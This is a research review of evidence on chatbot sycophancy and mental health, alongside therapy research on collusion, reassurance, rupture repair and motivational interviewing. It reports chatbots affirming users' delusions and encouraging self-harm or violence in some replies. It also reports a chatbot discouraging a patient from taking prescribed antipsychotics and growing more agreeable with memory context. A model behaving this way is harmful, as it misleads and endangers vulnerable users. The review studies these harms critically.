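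The researchers checked 560 of these decisions against the majority view of three human raters, and Gemini agreed in 77.9% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.566 between Gemini and the human majority. A similar measure among the human raters was 0.613, so they also found many messages hard to classify.

Gemini reported 116 matches that the human majority rejected and missed only 8 that the majority accepted. In the randomly drawn half of the sample, Gemini reported 49 matches and people found 25. The study's frequencies are therefore probably too high, for some codes by a factor of two or more.

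The March 2026 preprint gives two figures for how many of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. The individual codes are more informative:

| Behaviour in chatbot messages | Average share of messages | Matches that human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Positive affirmation | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Attributing grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
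| Summarising what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |

Summarising shows understanding, and therapists do it routinely, so its classification as sycophancy is doubtful. Positive affirmation is closer to the usual meaning of sycophancy, and its label was fairly reliable. It was common, at 65%, but Moore and colleagues did not code the records of people who had used the same models without harm. GPT-4o may have affirmed nearly everyone that often, in which case affirmation alone cannot explain why these 19 people were harmed.

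Chatbots endorsed delusions in 29% of their messages, about twice the 15.5% rate for users. The chatbots may have been leading the users, or the gap could arise because each chatbot message was more likely to contain such a statement, if those messages were longer. The two-way model in *The Dynamics of Delusion* addresses more directly who was leading.

Two researchers checked every message that Gemini had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, it encouraged violence in a third of cases according to one part of the preprint and 17% according to another. A detailed breakdown shows encouragement in 33.3% of cases and discouragement in 16.7%, so the 17% appears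 to be the discouragement rate, mislabelled.

Even the 33.3% is uncertain. In the validation sample, human raters confirmed only three of the ten messages that Gemini labelled as facilitating violence. Only two participants sent five or more messages with violent thoughts, so the percentage describes very few people. Still, some individual replies were alarming. One user threatened to kill staff at an AI company who he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him.

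### Do some messages keep people talking?

Moore and colleagues also asked whether certain messages go with longer conversations. For each code, they fitted a regression of the form

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation completed) + error.

Raising e to the power β₁ gives the ratio of the expected remaining length with the code to that without it. After a user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. Chatbot claims of sentience and attributions of grand significance were also associated with longer conversations.

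The regression shows that romantic messages occur more often in long conversations, but this doesn't establish that the messages kept people talking. The number of messages remaining is the conversation's total length multiplied by the fraction still to come, so with that fraction held constant, the number remaining varies only with total length.

Reverse causation could easily produce that pattern. A 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages before its midpoint in which romance can develop, while a ten-message conversation has only five. Differences between users could also produce it. Two participants contributed 48% of all the messages, and the regression does not compare each person's romantic conversations with that person's other conversations. If one of them had very long conversations and also sought romance, length and romance would be correlated even if neither caused the other.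 Moore and colleagues say that such topics could either promote heavy use or result from it.

Within three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The order of events is at least clear here, but "usual" refers to all 19 records together, including those with little or no romance, so part of the increase reflects which user was talking. The preprint gives the number of users involved as both 19 and 15. The lower figure matches the number who sent at least five romantic messages.

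### What accumulated context does to the chatbot

The chatbot's behavior may change as well as the user's, since many products feed earlier conversations, or a summary of them, into new ones. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this added context makes models more agreeable.

The researchers had 38 students at American colleges spend two weeks asking a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask an AI. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used. Readers had found the poster at fault in all ten, and each ended with a question like "Was I wrong?". A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest the user had done anything wrong.

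Each model answered first with no background, then with a student's full conversation, and then with a memory profile (a short summary of what the conversation revealed about the student). The table shows the percentage of replies that were sycophantic without background, and the change in percentage points with each kind of context.

| Model | No background | Full conversation | Memory profile |
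|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Gemini sided with the user in fewer than a third of cases without a memory profile and in about three quarters with one. However, the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information in the profile. In their analysis, how well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference to how much it agreed.

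Some models became more sycophantic even when the added conversations were about facts and writing tasks unrelated to the user. Sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT-4.1 Mini. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from the length of the context rather than information about the user.

The pattern was different when students rated how closely a model's explanations of political topics, such as immigration or taxes, matched their own views. Giving the model their conversations made no overall difference, but the match was closer by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when the model could infer their politics accurately.

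A GPT-4o judge decided which advice was sycophantic, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators in 81.5% of cases. The same judge rated the replies with and without context, so if it were generally too lenient or too strict, that would affect both and is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 points. However, the researchers built the memory profiles themselves, and commercial memory systems may work differently. GPT-5.1 used this kind of context without becoming noticeably more agreeable.

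These results show a limit of the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which the AI kept no record of earlier sessions. In a product with memory, someone might receive more agreement after two weeks than on the first day, even if they asked an identical question. But Jain and colleagues compared two weeks of context with none, and did not check whether the second week added to the effect of the first. They also measured changes only in the models, and did not test whether two weeks of chatting had changed how the students judged their own behaviour. The students never acted on the advice.

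## Clinical findings on collusion, reassurance and chatbot-related delusions

Long before chatbots, therapists worried that a helper could prolong a problem by being too obliging. They call it collusion when a helper tacitly joins a client in avoiding what the client needs to face.

Suppose a man starts therapy because he is afraid to speak up at work, and he agrees to ask his manager for a meeting before the next session. He comes back saying the week was too busy and starts a funny story about his brother. The therapist suspects he is avoiding the subject. But when she raised it last time, he went silent and she spent the rest of the hour worrying that she had hurt him, so she asks about the brother. Both of them are relieved, and the man still hasn't spoken to his manager.

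The therapist has not praised him or agreed with anything false, so a test for flattery or factual error would miss the problem. A chatbot could make much the same mistake with the woman with the curt text messages if it helped her word a cheerful reply every evening and never asked why she doesn't talk to her partner.

Most of the literature on collusion consists of case reports by therapists, many of them psychoanalysts, who realised afterwards what they and a client had both been avoiding. These reports explain how collusion can arise, but they can't show how common it is or how much harm it does, partly because the therapist who took part is also the one judging what happened. Deacon, Farrell and colleagues (2013) measured something close to collusion in *Assessing Therapist Reservations About Exposure Therapy for Anxiety Disorders*. They asked therapists about their misgivings over exposure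 therapy, in which clients deliberately face what they fear. Therapists with stronger misgivings chose a more cautious treatment for a hypothetical client with obsessive-compulsive disorder. This suggests that a helper's own discomfort affects how much they ask of a client, though the study did not track outcomes for real clients.

### Accommodation by relatives

Researchers have better measurements from families. Accommodation means that relatives take part in a person's anxious rituals or avoidance. For example, a mother might answer her son when he asks every night whether the doors are locked. His relief encourages him to ask again, as the woman's might. It also spares his mother a scene at bedtime, which makes her more likely to keep answering.

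*Untouched*, an article on touch in OCD, cites a 2012 study in which nearly half of people with the disorder sought reassurance from someone else. *A Meta-Analysis of Family Accommodation and OCD Symptom Severity* (Wu, McGuire and colleagues, 2016) pooled 41 studies and found a correlation of about 0.4 between accommodation and symptom severity. Severely ill children ask for more accommodation, so their parents would provide more even if it did no harm. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that accommodation makes OCD worse.

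Researchers can test whether accommodation keeps anxiety going by changing only what the relatives do. In Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions (SPACE), the therapist meets the parents and does not treat the child. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes the 12 weekly sessions. Parents learn to respond supportively by acknowledging the child's fear and expressing confidence that the child can cope. They then choose one accommodation to reduce, tell the child the plan in a letter, and keep to it. Once that has worked, they choose another. The boy's mother might write that she will answer the question about the doors only once a night.

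In *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders to either SPACE or cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which therapists worked directly with the children. SPACE was not worse than CBT by more than a margin set in advance. *Mindful Parenting Group Intervention for Parents of Children with Anxiety Disorders* describes the two treatments as equally effective in reducing the children's anxiety.

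This trial is the closest anyone has come to a causal test of whether withdrawing accommodation helps. The therapists never treated the children in the SPACE group, so any treatment effect must have come through the parents. Some children would have improved without treatment, and the trial had no untreated group for comparison. But SPACE did about as well as CBT, which has outperformed waiting lists in other trials.

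The result still doesn't isolate the effect of accommodation. In SPACE, parents answer fewer anxious questions and also tell their children that they believe in them, and either change could have helped.

Other studies are less informative. In *Tele-SPACE*, the mothers of 50 children with anxiety disorders or OCD attended the programme in online groups. Afterwards they accommodated their children's symptoms less and reported less anxiety in their children, but there was no comparison group, and the mothers knew what the programme was meant to achieve. *A Qualitative Study of Participant Feedback on an Acceptance and Commitment Therapy* notes that involving parents in a child's CBT has not improved short-term results, but this finding covers many kinds of parental involvement, much of which may not have addressed accommodation.

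### Reassurance-seeking and co-rumination

In research on depression, excessive reassurance-seeking means repeatedly asking others whether they really care, even after they have said they do. According to one theory, the questions wear people out and they pull away, which then seems to confirm the fear that they don't care. Starr and Davila (2008) pooled the evidence in *Excessive Reassurance Seeking, Depression, and Interpersonal Rejection*. Reassurance-seeking had a correlation of 0.32 with depression but only 0.14 with rejection by others, which gives the theory modest support at best.

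Friends can also prolong a problem through co-rumination, in which they go over it repeatedly, speculate about it and dwell on how bad it feels. Rose (2002) introduced the idea in *Co-Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys*, a survey of 608 schoolchildren. Those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety.

Rose and colleagues later followed 813 pupils for six months. Among girls, but not boys, co-rumination predicted a later rise in symptoms, and symptoms predicted more co-rumination. Each could therefore keep increasing the other, as in the formal models of chatbots. But the study was observational, so something else, such as a bad term at school, could have increased both.

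In co-rumination, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people value the conversation and feel understood. Friends who co-ruminate take turns, but a chatbot has no problems of its own to discuss, so the user's problem can fill the whole conversation.

### Reassurance from chatbots

Clinicians who treat OCD now describe chatbots in the role relatives used to play. Elias Aboujaoude, who runs Stanford's OCD clinic, told CrisisTalk that over the previous six to ten months it had become clearer that general-purpose chatbots may reinforce patients' reassurance-seeking and perfectionism.

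In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for people with OCD. In 31 of them, people described compulsions involving AI, such as asking it for reassurance, confessing to it or having it make decisions. Some used a chatbot to avoid burdening their families. One person had started asking ChatGPT questions they used to ask friends, and suspected that the friends thought the OCD had improved. If this is common, the people best placed to notice a worsening habit may mistake it for recovery.

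Another person found ChatGPT harder to give up than Google because its answers addressed the details of their fear. But one poster said AI reassurance ended their spirals every time, and another said ChatGPT had begun refusing to give it. Barkhuff coded the posts alone, and people who are struggling may be more likely to post, so the study documents the behaviour but doesn't show how common it is or whether it worsens OCD.

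The effect of an answer may depend on who receives it. Occhino-Moede, Sulivan-Pascual and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults*, interviewed 24 adults with OCD, mostly about technologies other than chatbots. One participant could sometimes stop searching after finding a website that seemed reliable. Another felt better after getting an answer, but then thought of other possibilities and kept searching. Zaboski and colleagues suggest asking people how they know when to stop. Someone seeking reassurance from a chatbot stops when the answer feels right, while someone using it to draft an email stops when the email is finished.

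Therapists have begun to adapt their usual methods to chatbots. The International OCD Foundation's *Digital Reassurance Seeking in OCD* (2026) recommends setting a timer when the urge to ask arises, starting at five minutes and gradually extending the delay. Sheppard Pratt, an American psychiatric hospital, tells patients to give a chatbot a standing instruction not to reassure them, much as they would coach a relative. Zaboski and colleagues warn that models follow such instructions imperfectly, that a distressed person can open a new session without them, and that testing whether the instruction still works could itself become a compulsion. Nobody has yet evaluated these strategies with chatbots.

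Health anxiety raises similar concerns. Cyberchondria is repeated online searching about health, accompanied by rising distress. *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* cites a meta-analysis in which cyberchondria and health anxiety correlated at 0.63. The correlation is strong partly because the definition of cyberchondria includes distress about health.

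*Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* reports no direct evidence yet that chatbots cause cyberchondria. It proposes a mechanism that does not require agreement, in which a chatbot can give different answers to the same question and the differences may leave an anxious person less certain than before. *Position* (2025) argues that overly cautious answers about health are dangerous for people with OCD and anxiety. If a chatbot responds to a harmless headache with a list of rare diseases, making it less agreeable would not help.

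### How far the comparison with relatives holds

Zaboski and colleagues call a chatbot's reassurance "digital accommodation". The comparison with human accommodation is plausible for the person seeking reassurance but weaker for the one giving it. The boy's mother answers because she can't bear to see him upset, and the therapist in the example changes the subject because she fears hurting her client. A chatbot has no relationship to protect or discomfort to escape, so its readiness to reassure must come from its training and instructions.

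This makes the problem easier to solve in one respect. SPACE takes 12 sessions to change how one set of parents responds, while a company can change a chatbot's replies for all its users in a single update.

A chatbot's refusal to reassure may also do less good than a mother's. When she tells her son that he can cope, she has seen him cope before, and he knows that she will be there in the morning. The same words from a chatbot carry less information. An adult who gets no reassurance from one chatbot can also try another, which a child can't easily do with a parent. Zaboski and colleagues expect some patients to turn to search engines, forums or relatives if treatment blocks the chatbot.

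The chatbot's ability to keep answering could also be a benefit. If asking too many questions harms people partly by driving others away, someone who asks a chatbot instead might keep more of their friends.

A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning people with OCD to a chatbot that answers their anxious questions or to one that acknowledges the worry, expresses confidence in them and leaves the doubt unresolved. Comparing the two groups' symptoms some weeks later would show whether withdrawing a chatbot's accommodation helps. Zaboski and colleagues also propose varying the properties of the answers while keeping the source the same, to separate the effect of fast, certain reassurance from the effect of getting it from a machine.

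### Delusions during heavy chatbot use

Psychiatrists have also reported patients whose delusions developed or grew during long conversations with a chatbot. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She spent another sleepless night urging the chatbot to "unlock" him and to use "magical realism energy".

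ChatGPT told her it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it told her she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother. Her delusions resolved with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

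Her other risk factors included depression, anxiety, a prescription stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, lack of sleep and what she described as a tendency towards magical thinking. The delusions came back three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and slept badly while travelling. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found much harder to manipulate.

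Pierre and colleagues concluded from the chat logs that ChatGPT had helped the patient's first delusions to form. But they noted that her relapse arose largely without its encouragement, which fits the view that its role was more coincidental than causal. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in the case, considered the chatbot unlikely to be the sole cause, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. The first episode also developed over a few days, so it provides little evidence about the effects of months of agreement.

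A London case gives stronger evidence that a chatbot can interfere with treatment. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had taken psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept about five hours in six nights. He told GPT-4o about what he took to be a spiritual awakening. It advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also told him that his brain was "finally unboxed", played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug, citing the chatbot's advice.

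Shah and Morrin think the drugs more likely caused his illness and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. He improved in the weeks after hospital staff barred him from using ChatGPT, but he was also sleeping, had stopped taking psychedelics and was on medication for part of that time. When he later gave the same prompt to a different model, it suggested that he speak to a health professional.

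In other cases the illness clearly came before the heavy use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. His hours with a chatbot increased only after six weeks of treatment had done little for his symptoms. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl with thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with a cold, a mild fever, a racing heart and a week of total insomnia, so doctors had to investigate physical causes too.

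The strongest evidence of new illness comes from people without such complications, but these cases are hard to find. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history, drug use or known neurological illness. But several sources of stress had built up before she became ill, and her mother had a history of depression.

### Symptom, trigger or aggravation

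Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported the case of the woman and her brother, compares heavy chatbot use to a patient taking many showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania, not its cause. López González explains in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that chatbot use could likewise be a symptom, but that it could also bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or make an illness that was already coming start sooner or become more severe. Sarma and colleagues plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which might show whether the first signs of illness came before or after the conversations changed.

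The largest set of clinical records comes from Denmark, where Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that they found 181 relevant notes on 126 patients and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. Delusions had worsened in 11 cases. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or questions about self-harm, and five involved patients with eating disorders who used chatbots to fixate on calories. A few patients had used chatbots compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts.

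The figure of 38 does not measure how often chatbots harm patients or how many illnesses they caused. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so most use probably went unrecorded, and Østergaard calls the known cases the tip of the iceberg. However, the researchers could not tell whether these patients would have got worse anyway. Notes describing possible harm became more frequent over time, but Aarhus University's *New research* attributes part of the increase to growing awareness among staff.

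The same notes contain signs of benefit. Petrova reports that 32 patients had used chatbots to understand their symptoms, for informal talk therapy or for company, and another 20 had used them for practical tasks. Østergaard still considers chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

Company estimates have a similar weakness. Shah and Morrin cite OpenAI's figure that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, so a service with hundreds of millions of users would have many users with psychosis even if it never made anyone ill. It would be useful to compare the rates of new psychosis in heavy chatbot users and in similar people who don't use chatbots heavily.

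Clinicians' tallies are more alarming but less systematic. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, mentions a Tennessee psychologist who in one year saw seven patients whose delusions escalated during sustained conversations with AI. Some of them had no history of mental illness. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users drifting towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. This gradual course would fit a compounding effect, but many psychotic episodes also begin with weeks of worsening when no chatbot is involved.

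Reviews published in 2026 have little more evidence to draw on. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis; six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on invented users. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* bases its proposed delusional feedback loop on a list of numbered cases, but at least two of these are an expert letter and a literature review rather than patients. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that existing reports can suggest mechanisms, such as sycophantic replies that reinforce a delusion, but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

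### Benefits and users' own accounts

Some clinicians see uses for chatbots in treatment. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* describes preliminary evidence that Woebot and Wysa, two chatbots designed for mental health, may help with depression and anxiety. Zaboski and colleagues suggest that a patient could use a chatbot between sessions to rehearse resisting a compulsion. They also warn therapists against removing help that patients rely on for ordinary tasks, because treatment that leaves someone unable to write an email replaces one impairment with another. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports on a survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, in which 35% had patients who used AI as an additional therapist and most respondents worried about possible harm.

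For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, all written in the second half of 2025. One user with health anxiety said that the chatbot supplied illness statistics without question and then offered more, which kept the worry going. Another had been sure that a project would succeed but gave up after deciding that this confidence came from flattery. Others feared that constant validation would encourage people to cut off friends who challenged them.

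Many users had noticed the flattery and worked around it. They tested ChatGPT with deliberately bad business ideas, compared its answers with those of other chatbots, or worded questions to avoid revealing the answer they wanted. One skipped the compliments. These people resemble the informed user in the formal models, who discounts a bot that agrees too often. But people who post about sycophancy are probably more alert to it than most.

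Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.5% of the discussions expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and 10% expressed positive ones. They searched for terms as loosely related as "letter", "press" and "attitude" and then counted words, so the figures are weak evidence of how many users are helped or harmed.

Some people credited validating chatbot replies with helping them to recognise abuse, get through a crisis or criticise themselves less. Noshin and colleagues conclude that sycophancy may be therapeutic for some vulnerable people and that developers should not try to eliminate it entirely. But one of their main examples is a mental health practitioner who valued GPT-4o for telling people that it took courage to seek support. A chatbot could acknowledge how hard that step was without endorsing the person's beliefs about, for example, a partner or an illness.

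## Psychotherapy research on disagreement, rupture and repair

A helper who stops colluding with a client has to say something unwelcome, and the client may then argue, go quiet or leave. Psychotherapy researchers study such moments through their effect on the therapeutic alliance. In 1979, the psychologist Edward Bordin defined the alliance as the bond between therapist and client and their agreement on the goals of therapy and the tasks meant to achieve them. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues pooled 295 studies of more than 30,000 patients in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (2018) and found that stronger alliances were associated with better outcomes. According to *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022), the alliance early in treatment accounted for about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

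Bordin's definition does not require therapist and client to share opinions. The man who is afraid to speak up at work has agreed with his therapist to ask his manager for a meeting, but he hasn't done it. That agreement gives her grounds to ask why, even if he dislikes the question.

### Ruptures that look like agreement

A rupture is a breakdown in the client and therapist's collaboration on goals or tasks, or a strain in their bond. In a confrontation rupture, the client moves against the therapist, for instance by complaining that therapy isn't working or by rejecting a suggestion. In a withdrawal rupture, the client moves away, perhaps by giving minimal answers, changing the subject or denying that anything is wrong. Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024), in *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, interpret withdrawal as giving up some say to stay close to the other person,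 and confrontation as giving up some closeness to keep one's say.

Suppose the therapist asks the man about his manager, and he tells her she is right and he'll do it this week, though he privately thinks the plan is hopeless. Under the Rupture Resolution Rating System, a scheme for coding recorded sessions, his answer is a withdrawal rupture even though it sounds cooperative. The scheme lists seven signs of withdrawal, including deferential behaviour, and seven of confrontation. Locati (2016) studied deferential behaviour in a single patient and described it as submission to another person's judgements and points of view.

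Withdrawal ruptures are more common than confrontations. In *Interpersonal Problems and Their Impact on Alliance Ruptures in Psychotherapy*, therapist and client pairs averaged 4.45 withdrawals and 1.69 confrontations over their first three sessions. Ruptures are also frequent overall. *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* (Schenk, Fürer and colleagues, 2020) cites one study in which observers found ruptures in almost every session, and another in which observers found them in 72% of sessions with ten adolescents who had borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by intense emotions and unstable relationships.

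Clients and therapists miss many of these ruptures. Schenk and colleagues note that self-report questionnaires pick up fewer than trained observers do. Researchers who look only for a drop in a client's alliance ratings are especially likely to overlook withdrawals. A smooth conversation and a good rating are therefore weak evidence that the client agrees. The problem is probably worse in a text chat, where "ok, thanks" could come from a satisfied user or from one who has given up.

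### How therapists repair a rupture

Repair begins when the therapist notices the strain. Here, the signs are that the man agreed faster than usual and his voice was flat. She tells him that he seemed to agree very quickly and asks how it felt when she mentioned his manager. He admits that he felt told off.

Next she acknowledges to him that she had raised the meeting twice without asking what made it so hard. Finally, they renegotiate the task. He will start by writing down two sentences he would like his manager to hear, and they will practise them together next time.

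The last step was repair rather than collusion because the therapist changed the task but kept the goal. Dropping the subject would also have ended the tension, but it would have abandoned the goal.

A session transcribed by Schenk and colleagues shows how a repair can start. A 16-year-old with borderline personality disorder kept answering questions with variations on "I do not know". The therapist eventually said the two of them seemed stuck, suggested the patient might feel pressured by all the questions, and asked whether that was so.

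Boswell, Constantino and colleagues (2024) write in *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* that theory and research support the main moves in this sequence: inviting patients to discuss the problem, exploring and validating how patients experienced it, and taking at least partial responsibility. But they add that researchers lack precise evidence on which strategy works for which kind of rupture.

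The order of the steps is also uncertain. In *Renegotiating tasks or goals as rupture repair*, Muran et al. (2022) developed a model of renegotiation with a panel of experts, then compared it against 12 sessions from six CBT cases. They found some support for many of the stages but less for the sequence. Therapists, and developers writing chatbot instructions, should therefore not treat the four steps as a fixed sequence.

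The timing of a challenge seems to matter. In a clinical consensus study by Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018), raters judged interventions aimed at change, such as pointing out a pattern in the client's behaviour, to be generally less effective during a rupture but effective in later sessions. On this view, the therapist should address the man's feeling of being told off before she suggests that he agrees with everyone to avoid conflict.

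### Ruptures, repair and outcomes

Two research groups have pooled the evidence on outcomes. *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, 2026) examined whether clients with more frequent or more intense ruptures do worse. Two analyses, both titled *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, 2011; Eubanks, Muran and Safran, 2019), examined whether clients do better when ruptures are repaired. The 2019 chapter also covered the effect of training therapists in repair.

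| What went with what | Source | Studies | People | r | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruptures and outcome | Babl and colleagues | 4 | 301 clients | −0.21 | −0.29 to −0.13 |
| Repair and outcome | Safran and colleagues | 3 | 148 clients | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Repair and outcome | Eubanks, Muran and Safran | 11 | 1,314 clients | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.47 |
| Training in repair and client outcome | Eubanks, Muran and Safran | 6 | 276 trainees | 0.11 | −0.09 to 0.30 |

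The correlation for ruptures is based on little data. Twelve of its 18 estimates come from one study of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder. In that study, more ruptures in a late session were associated with worse symptoms but better social functioning.

The later analysis in the table, according to its abstract, compared patients whose ruptures were repaired with patients whose ruptures were not. That comparison doesn't show whether a repaired rupture is better than none, so it gives a helper no reason to provoke conflict in order to repair it. Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018) raises the possibility that a repaired rupture helps more than having none, but cautions that the links may not be causal.

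Clients who repair a rupture may also have been more likely to improve from the start. Schenk and colleagues describe a study in which patients with more severe personality problems before treatment were less likely to show a pattern of rupture and repair. Patients who showed the pattern improved more, but their milder problems could explain both the repair and the improvement. Few studies adjust for such differences.

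A client's improvement could also cause what looks like a repair. Many studies infer a repair from alliance ratings that dip and then recover. A client whose depression lifts for some other reason, such as a new job, may then rate the alliance higher, and researchers would record a repaired rupture.

Other findings that Schenk and colleagues review are mixed. In one sample, half the patients showed a dip and recovery, but this was not associated with outcome. Among adolescents with borderline personality disorder, those who dropped out had more ruptures per session than those who stayed, although therapists tried to repair the same proportion of ruptures in both groups.

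Comparing therapists who are trained in repair with those who aren't comes closest to testing whether better repair causes better outcomes. The pooled effect of training was not significant, but with only six studies, the confidence interval runs from a slight harm to a benefit as large as the correlation between repair and outcome. The effect was stronger when the training was closer to CBT, when treatment was brief and when fewer patients had personality disorders.

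Training therapists to work on the alliance might help. In one study, therapists received this training partway through a 30-session course of CBT, some after session 8 and others after session 16. Afterward, they blamed and directed their patients less, and the patients followed the therapist's lead less and expressed themselves more. Patients who expressed themselves more had better outcomes, and those who appeased or blamed the therapist had worse ones. These links to outcome are also correlational, but they fit the idea that a compliant patient is not necessarily making progress.

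### Confronting drinkers or drawing them out

Researchers have tested more directly how to challenge people in treatment for drinking. Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up that assessed their drinking and gave them feedback. They randomly assigned people to receive the feedback in a confrontational style, to receive it in a client-centred style or to join a waiting list.

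*Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) describes the two counselling styles. In the confrontational style, counsellors tried to persuade clients that they needed to change and challenged any resistance. In the client-centred style, they listened, reflected back what they heard and drew out the clients' own concerns. The same counsellors used both styles, so differences between counsellors cannot explain the results.

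Clients cut their drinking by 57% within six weeks and maintained the reduction for a year. The two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking, although a trial with roughly 14 people per group could have missed even a fairly large difference. Clients in the client-centred group, however, argued for change about twice as much as those in the other group and resisted about half as much.

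The trial's best-known result is that the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (r = 0.65). The correlation is large but imprecise. Even if it covered all 42 people, its confidence interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.8. It also doesn't establish that confrontation made people drink, because counsellors may have confronted the clients who were most determined to keep drinking.

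Miller and Rose cite an earlier experiment in which clinicians switched between directive and reflective styles within a session. Clients' resistance rose when clinicians were directive and fell when they were reflective, which suggests that confrontation provokes resistance. The evidence linking resistance to later drinking is weaker because it is only correlational.

Clients in both groups, including those with client-centred counsellors, received feedback on their own results, even when it was unwelcome. The trial compared two ways of delivering a challenge, so it gives no reason to think that leaving the challenge out would have worked as well.

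Miller developed the client-centred style into motivational interviewing, in which the client, not the counsellor, makes the arguments for change. The method assumes that people with a harmful habit usually have mixed feelings about it. If the counsellor argues for one side, the client tends to defend the other. A counsellor might therefore ask a drinker what worries him about his evening drinking and then explore his answer.

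More than 200 trials of motivational interviewing had appeared by 2009. In three of them, clients who had a single session before entering a treatment programme were twice as likely to be fully abstinent three to six months later. In a trial of 1,726 people with drinking problems, a four-session version did about as well as two 12-session treatments. But Miller and Rose also list trials that found no benefit for eating disorders, smoking, drug use and drinking, and in some large trials the method worked at certain sites and not at others.

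The evidence that the method works is stronger than the evidence for why it works. In two early analyses, clients who argued for change more often did not go on to change more than others. A later analysis found that stronger commitment predicted abstinence, especially when clients expressed it towards the end of the session. So a client may give many good reasons to stop without intending to stop.

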